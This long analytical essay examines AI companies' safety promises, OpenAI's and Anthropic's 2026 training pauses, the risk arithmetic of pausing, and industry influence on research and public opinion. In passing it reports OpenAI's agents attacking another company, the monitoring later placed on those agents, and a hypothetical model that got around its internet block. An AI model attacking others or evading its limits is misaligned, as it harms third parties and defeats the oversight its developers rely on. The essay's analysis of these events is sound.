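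Anthropic announced the change openly, so it wasn't saying one thing and doing another. But it had benefited from the original promise for more than two years, while keeping it was fairly cheap. Amodei writes that many people Anthropic has hired joined because it was known for some responsible practice. When candidates give that reason, he writes, other companies become more interested in copying the practice, which he calls a "Race to the Top". By the same reasoning, a company that drops a promise makes it easier for others to drop theirs.

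In the same month, Anthropic kept a different promise even though it had more to lose. It held to its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in its dispute with the US military, which put a contract worth up to $200 million at risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal, so a competitor was going ahead here too, but Anthropic still didn't give way. According to Voss, a federal judge ruled in August that the government's blacklisting of the company was unlawful, though a second case was still pending.

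The difference may simply be how much Anthropic stood to lose. It could afford to lose the military contract, but falling far behind in training could ruin the company. Or the two promises may have had different purposes. Someone who thinks mass surveillance is wrong has a reason to refuse to take part even if a rival will do it instead. A promise not to train dangerous models is worth keeping mainly if it makes a catastrophe less likely, and Anthropic had come to doubt that it would.

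Companies also neglect safety measures that cost almost nothing. In August 2025 Reuters published internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Removing them cost almost nothing, so expense doesn't explain why Meta hadn't done it sooner. But denial and delay can eventually be expensive. A year later Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 51 attorneys general that Facebook and Instagram encouraged compulsive use by young people, as Voss reports. Meta didn't have to admit wrongdoing, and the payments average at most $1.7 billion a year, about 1 percent of its 2024 revenue.

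### OpenAI's pause in August

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, had committed it to pausing development of any model that reached a "Critical" level of danger. On August 7, 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached that level. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

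Eleven days later, OpenAI described a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety.

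OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting engineers' time or the delay. The new monitoring may prove more expensive. OpenAI estimates that it uses about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it covers, so every $100 million the company spends on running models under this monitoring adds roughly $20 million. This recurring cost is better evidence of concern than a two-week pause, because the company has to keep paying it after news coverage fades.

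OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause, which might have been enough even if it were indifferent to catastrophe. If its agents attacked another company, it could face lawsuits and new laws just as it was preparing to sell shares. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the effort was legitimate but told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, and Joshua Achiam, who had criticised the subpoenas to nonprofits, had recently left, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

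The pause was also partial, as smaller training runs, research and product work continued. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical and set out the safeguards it would need for release. By mid-September, OpenAI was training a more powerful model. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023. It had good reasons to update an old document, but like Anthropic, it was revising a promise soon after that promise had started to constrain it.

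Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had concluded in a risk report that it didn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards described there. The two companies had different models, incidents and policies, and Anthropic had given up its stricter policy in February, so its conclusion doesn't mean that it was less worried than OpenAI.

### Anthropic's delay in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model in order to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. The delay was to last at least six weeks, until January, and Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

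The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who want a much longer slowdown, modelled both measures. Lifland reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he and his colleagues think this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic is continuing its other research, so its staff can test better methods during the delay and use them when the training begins.

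The 14-day wait could matter more. If Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid progress, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the forecasters think would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. These estimated delays are medians of wide ranges, and they come from a model of events that haven't happened yet.

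In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the race to superintelligence to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer of a 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a decisive level, so the waits would add up to 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because the previous model could keep doing research during each wait.

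Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offering price the week before, but rose about 8 percent to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement. The price may have risen for other reasons, or investors may have thought a careful company was less likely to have a ruinous accident. Either way, if the delay set the company back only a few days and didn't hurt its share price, it is weak evidence of how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

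A delay can be useful without being a sacrifice for the company. If Anthropic spends the six weeks fixing weaknesses that an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit, the public is safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive only two days later. The forecasters measured only the time gained and did not measure how the company used it.

Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Claude is better evidence. The company had a working version in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly because it feared starting a race, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first and got almost no publicity for it at the time. But it couldn't have known how valuable that chance was, so even this decision doesn't show that it would make the same choice again.

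### Why stopping alone may not help

The companies' main argument for not doing more is that a rival would take the lead. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The argument is reasonable, but it depends on assumptions that a company might be tempted to make too easily.

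A careful company can raise the overall risk of catastrophe by pausing if the pause makes a careless rival more likely to finish first. Suppose the two are racing to build a very powerful system. The careful company's system would have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the careless company's would have a 15 percent chance. If the careful company has a 60 percent chance of finishing first, the overall risk is 9 percent. Now suppose a pause would cut the risk from its own system to 3 percent but reduce its chance of finishing first to 30 percent. The overall risk would rise to 11.4 percent.

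If the pause had reduced the company's chance of finishing first only to 55 percent, the overall risk would have fallen to 8.4 percent. At 50 percent, the pause would have left the risk unchanged. A company with a comfortable lead can therefore pause for a fairly long time without raising the overall risk, and almost any company should be able to accept a delay of 2 or 3 days.

The argument also assumes that the company is safer than its rival. If both companies' systems carried a 10 percent risk and a pause would cut one company's to 8 percent, pausing would reduce the overall risk no matter how far that company fell behind. People at any company can believe that theirs is the careful one, and the belief suits them. Jacob Coxon complained that Anthropic's staff believed this about Anthropic.

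Amodei gives two other reasons for continuing, the benefits of AI and the need to stop authoritarian states from building it first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is a serious commitment on its face, but nobody could hold him to it unless he named the evidence that would change his mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

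A company that wants to halt training but fears its rivals could promise to halt if they do too. It could name the training it would halt, the rivals that would have to join it, and the evaluators who would check. The company would lose nothing unless the rivals accepted, in which case it would have to keep an expensive promise. The antitrust suit against the four AI companies now gives their lawyers a reason to advise against making such an offer unless the government asks for it.

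## Effects on expert and public opinion

A legislator deciding whether to make AI companies slow down will probably ask researchers how dangerous AI is, and will care what voters think. The companies employ many of those researchers, fund others, and talk to voters directly. If this changes what researchers or voters believe, a company could benefit from doubts or fears it never voices itself.

### Company money in university research

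In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) asked whether technology companies had gained the kind of influence over universities that tobacco companies once had. They listed the computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and searched for grants or awards each had received from 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI.

Funding could be established for 149 of the 267 professors studied, and 77 of those (52 percent) had received company money. Because the funding of the other 118 was unknown, the share for all 267 could be anywhere from 29 to 73 percent. Among professors who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of the 33 with known funding (58 percent) had taken company money. The share was also 58 percent for professors working on AI in general, so this doesn't suggest that companies were singling out ethicists.

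The figures are higher if they include professors who once worked for one of the companies or received a graduate fellowship from one. By that standard, 32 of 33 ethics researchers had a financial tie, though for some the tie may have been an internship many years earlier.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding can distort research even if companies don't intend it to, because professors who need grants will tend to propose projects that funders like. They don't claim that the companies meant to influence anyone, since they had no archive of internal documents like the tobacco industry's. Their argument is plausible, but they only counted payments. Unlike Barnes and Bero's study of reviews on passive smoking, theirs didn't test whether funded researchers reached different conclusions.

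The study also predates ChatGPT and covers four elite universities. More recently, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that companies were funding a growing number of AI papers, and that other researchers cited these papers more than unfunded ones.

### Which harms company researchers study

A company can also influence expert opinion through the subjects its researchers choose. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted by topic 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about using human feedback to train models, and 19 were about interpreting what happens inside them. Only one involved building a deceptive model to study, and none focused on the dangers of several AI systems interacting.

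Delaney and colleagues then considered how each kind of research might benefit a company, whether by improving its reputation, helping it comply with regulation, or making its products more useful. Training on human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to offend customers and better at answering them, so companies have reason to fund it even if they don't care about catastrophe. Delaney and colleagues expected three neglected subjects to progress slowly without outside funding, because companies had little to gain from them.

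The pattern fits commercial interest, but researchers may also have chosen human feedback because it was the most practical method for the models they had. The count also leaves out unpublished work, and companies review papers before releasing them. Incentives can change quickly. None of the 80 papers was about controlling models that might be misaligned, yet by August 2026 OpenAI was paying for expensive monitoring of its own agents, after the Hugging Face attack gave it a commercial reason to do so.

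*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research on generative AI at five companies and six American universities. Of 9,439 papers dated January 2020 to March 2025, it classified 1,178 as research on safety or reliability. Company researchers increasingly concentrated on testing and aligning models before release, and gave less attention to problems such as bias in products people were already using.

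They also searched titles and abstracts for words about high-risk uses and harms, such as "clinician", "misinformation" and "addictive". About 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. The table compares some of these subjects. It divides each paper among institutions by how many of its authors worked at each.

| Subject | University papers | Share of university output | Company papers | Share of company output |
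|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 1.5% | 8 | 0.5% |
| Medicine | 53 | 1.5% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 0.4% | 6 | 0.4% |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 0.8% | 24 | 1.6% |

Compared with universities, companies gave about a third as much of their attention to misinformation and twice as much to hallucinations and coding errors. This complicates the theory that companies are most guarded about dangers that look like defects, since a chatbot that invents facts is clearly defective. But customers notice such errors themselves, so a company gains little by keeping quiet about them and a lot by fixing them.

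None of the papers dealt with users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them, although families were already suing Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Companies have an obvious reason to avoid that subject, but the universities avoided it too, possibly because only the companies have records of what users and chatbots say to each other. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies with the best data on these harms have the least reason to study them in public.

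Many of the counts are small, and a keyword search would miss a paper on loneliness that used none of the chosen words. The companies' choices still matter because other researchers read their work. Company papers averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for university papers.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. Their counts can't separate the two, because a company that talked about catastrophe to distract people from its products would publish much the same papers as one whose researchers sincerely feared it.

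### Ties that readers cannot see

Readers can allow for a researcher's interests only if they know about them. The most detailed recent evidence on this concerns social media research, which some of the same companies fund. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. They searched public records for recent funding, employment or collaboration linking the articles' authors to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X.

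They found such a tie for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent disclosed one anywhere in the text. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie recent enough to disclose. Many of these ties were mild, since the most common was co-writing a paper with a company's employees. But the search probably missed a lot of funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues checked journal editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

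Articles with industry ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This pattern would suit a company that preferred to blame its users for misinformation. Bak-Coleman and colleagues can't show that companies caused the difference. A company could also produce it without changing anyone's mind, by funding scientists who were already more interested in users.

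Researchers who don't disclose a company tie aren't necessarily hiding it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes several cases in which researchers acknowledged company funding but still declared no competing interests. According to the paper, this happens because researchers often think their ties are irrelevant to their work.

A 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, called for more evidence before governments adopted far-reaching regulation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that 5 of the article's 17 authors, including Meta's vice president of AI research and cofounders of several AI start-ups, had company affiliations that the article didn't disclose. The article's position is reasonable, and 12 other people signed it, but a legislator would have wanted to know that some of the authors' companies could lose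 money from such regulation.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) shows a better way to handle conflicts of interest. Its authors had financial or institutional interests in the subject and disclosed them fully to their peer reviewers. The reviewers, working under RAND's quality rules, then had to consider whether the interviews, workshops or scoring could have favoured the authors' side. Other journals and research groups could do the same with little effort.

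### Whether researchers in industry worry less

If commercial interest makes researchers less worried about AI risk, those at companies should be less worried than those at universities. Several surveys allow a rough comparison.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Respondents from industry and academia gave the same median chance, 5 percent, of an outcome as bad as human extinction, though those in industry were slightly more hopeful about very good outcomes. The wording of the question affected answers more than the respondent's employer did. The median was 5 percent for a question about AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and 10 percent for a question about the same outcome resulting from people's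 inability to control AI.

Some researchers object to this survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If other sceptics also declined, the estimates could be too high. But this would affect the comparison between industry and academia only if sceptics in one group were more likely to decline than those in the other.

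For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most, rather than asking for probabilities. They received 4,260 usable responses in June and July 2024, 77 percent of them from people at universities or research organisations. Of those who answered this question, 3 percent named existential risk. Karanam, a member of the team, reports in the article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that this figure was consistent across academia and industry.

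This result is consistent with the AI Impacts survey, because someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of extinction might still worry more about criminals using AI next year. Researchers' beliefs about the technology made more difference to their answers than their employers did. About 5 percent of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't.

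O'Donovan and colleagues found differences by employer. Researchers in companies were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 percent, compared with 4 percent elsewhere) and slightly more likely to name jobs (9 percent, compared with 7). Almost no company researchers named the environment. Company researchers therefore seem more impatient with public fears, but they aren't uniformly less worried themselves.

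In a smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 experts to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. The average rating was 3.57 in industry and 3.27 in academia, but fewer than 20 respondents worked in industry, so the gap of 0.3 has a margin of error of at least 0.6 in either direction. Industry respondents were less likely than academics to say that safety work wastes time.

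Safety researchers were the exception in Field's survey. They averaged 1.57, although there were only about ten of them and most came from a single fellowship programme. Studying AI safety seems to have mattered much more than being paid by a company.

AI experts at universities and companies differ most clearly in how much they trust companies. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI experts between August and October 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so company employees weren't simply more trusting of institutions.

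| Survey and question | Industry | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: median chance of an outcome as bad as extinction | 5% | 5% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024: most worried about existential risk | about 3% | about 3% |
| Field, 2025: agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.27 |
| Pew Research Center, 2024: little or no confidence in companies | 39% | 60% |

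These surveys therefore show that company employees trust companies more, but not that researchers in industry are less worried about catastrophe than academics. The results that O'Donovan and colleagues quote from a 2025 AAAI survey of 475 people don't settle the matter, because they aren't divided by employer. In that survey, 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

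"Industry" is also a broad category that can include both an engineer who builds fraud detectors for a bank and a researcher training Anthropic's next model. Staff at frontier companies have the most at stake, but these surveys don't separate them out. All four surveys predate the incidents and much more capable models of 2026, which could have changed opinions on both sides.

### Why a gap would not prove influence

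If a new survey found that company researchers were much less worried about AI risk than other researchers, their jobs might have changed their minds, but people also choose employers partly based on what they already believe.

The difference in trust that Pew Research Center found between company and university researchers could arise without anybody changing their mind. For example, of 1,000 new researchers, 505 might trust AI companies and 495 might not. If 305 of the first group and 195 of the second took company jobs and the rest stayed at universities, 39 percent of company researchers would distrust the companies, compared with 60 percent of university researchers, the same percentages as in the survey.

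Company and university researchers can differ in other ways too. In the same survey, 63 percent of male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States, compared with 36 percent of female experts. If men made up a larger share of the company experts than of the university experts, gender could explain some of the apparent effect of working for a company.

Who a company hires can also hide how working there changes employees' views. Suppose Anthropic's recruits typically put the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent when they joined, and working there gradually lowered their estimate to 5 percent. If academics' typical estimate was also 5 percent, a survey might find that the two groups agreed and miss the change.

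University researchers are a poor comparison group because many of them also have commercial interests. Abdalla and Abdalla found that 125 of the 148 professors they could classify had a financial tie to a large technology company. Even professors with no such tie have a stake in AI's reputation because it affects their own. The surveys may therefore compare people with a large stake in AI to people with a smaller one.

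A better study would ask the same people for their estimates before and after they changed jobs. It would still need to account for why they moved, since people who were already becoming less worried might be more willing to join a company. Researchers could reduce this problem by finding a nearly random event that makes some people more likely to enter industry. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied the careers of 150,000 computer scientists and found that publishing at AI conferences predicts a move to a top technology firm. They also used a leading conference's acceptance decisions to compare similar authors. If some of those decisions are partly random and acceptance makes authors more likely to join companies, a later survey of accepted and rejected authors could show whether the jobs changed their opinions.

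### Public trust in the companies

In August 2024, Pew Research Center found that 59 percent of 5,410 American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Among AI experts, 55 percent said the same, although they were far more optimistic than the public about AI itself.

The public has also become more worried about AI. Research!America's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* reports a poll that asked people to choose between two statements, one that AI presents significant risks and the other that it has "tremendous potential." The share who chose significant risks rose from about 33 percent in 2020 to 49 percent in 2026, while the share who chose tremendous potential fell from about 52 to 43 percent.

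This doesn't clearly support the investor Gavin Baker's view that Amodei's warnings turned people against AI, because the statement about risk gave job losses, loss of privacy and misuse of data as examples and didn't mention extinction. People also had reasons for concern that didn't depend on anything Amodei said. Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives* (2026) notes that technology companies had cut more than 100,000 jobs so far that year and that communities across the country were opposing data centres.

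Asking people whether companies behave responsibly is different from asking whether companies tell the truth. Someone who thinks OpenAI is reckless may readily believe its admission that its agents attacked another company, because the admission hurts OpenAI, but may dismiss its next claim to have fixed the problem. Pollsters could learn more by asking separately whether people believe companies' warnings and whether they believe companies' reassurances.

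### What experiments show about warnings

Polls can't show which messages changed people's minds, and the audience for a message is often unusual. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of an event at Harvard, found that before the event, the audience put the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average, compared with 16.2 percent on a slightly different question in the AI Impacts survey. People who go to a talk on AI risk are probably much more worried than people who don't, so their reactions are weak evidence of how everyone else would respond.

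Researchers can avoid this by running an experiment and choosing at random who sees a message. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran one to test the complaint that talk of extinction makes people care less about harm AI is already doing. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), participants who saw stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms.

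This counts against the version of the complaint about public attention. It also means companies can't rely on extinction warnings to distract the public from a faulty chatbot. But the warnings did raise fear of catastrophe, so they could still help a company that wanted its technology to seem powerful.

Governments and research funders may behave differently from individuals, who can worry about two things at once, because legislatures have limited time and laboratories have limited budgets. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the claim that talk of extinction distracts from immediate harms largely unsupported for institutions too, because attention to those harms had held steady or even grown alongside such talk. However, Strauss and colleagues found that companies' research paid less attention to bias as it concentrated on testing and alignment. The research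 record doesn't show whether fear of catastrophe caused the change or whether the companies would have lost interest in bias anyway.

### How to test a reassuring message

Hoes and Gilardi tested alarming stories, but a company that plays down a danger puts out reassuring ones. Testing reassuring stories would require a different experiment, which could use the invented case of the model that got around its internet block.

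Researchers would randomly assign participants to four groups. The first would read only the company's published sentence about failures in fewer than 1 percent of runs. The second would read the same sentence with a note that the company's communications staff had edited it. The third would read the full findings, including what the company left out. The fourth would read something unrelated.

Everyone would then estimate how likely the model was to violate its limits again, and say whether the government should require an outside test before release. The difference between the first and third groups would show how much the omissions had changed people's opinions. The closer the second group's answers were to the third's, the more the note about the company's role would have corrected for the omissions.

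A second version could test hidden funding. All participants would read the same reassuring articles by a professor, but only half would learn that an AI company had paid for her research. Some of the articles should be accurate, because a disclosure that made people reject true and false reassurances equally would make them more suspicious but not better informed.

These experiments would need many participants. Suppose half of those who read the full findings want an outside test, compared with 45 percent of those who read only the company's sentence. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If the note about the company's role removed half of the effect, they would need about 6,200 people in each group to detect the improvement. They should also question participants again a month later to see whether the effect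 lasts long enough to influence an election.

A single message in a survey is much weaker than years of interviews, advertisements and news coverage, so a small effect on respondents wouldn't prove that companies have little influence. Companies could also test statements this way before publishing them. If a company's test showed that a literally true statement left most readers with a false idea of the danger, and the company published it anyway, the results would be strong evidence that it meant to mislead readers.
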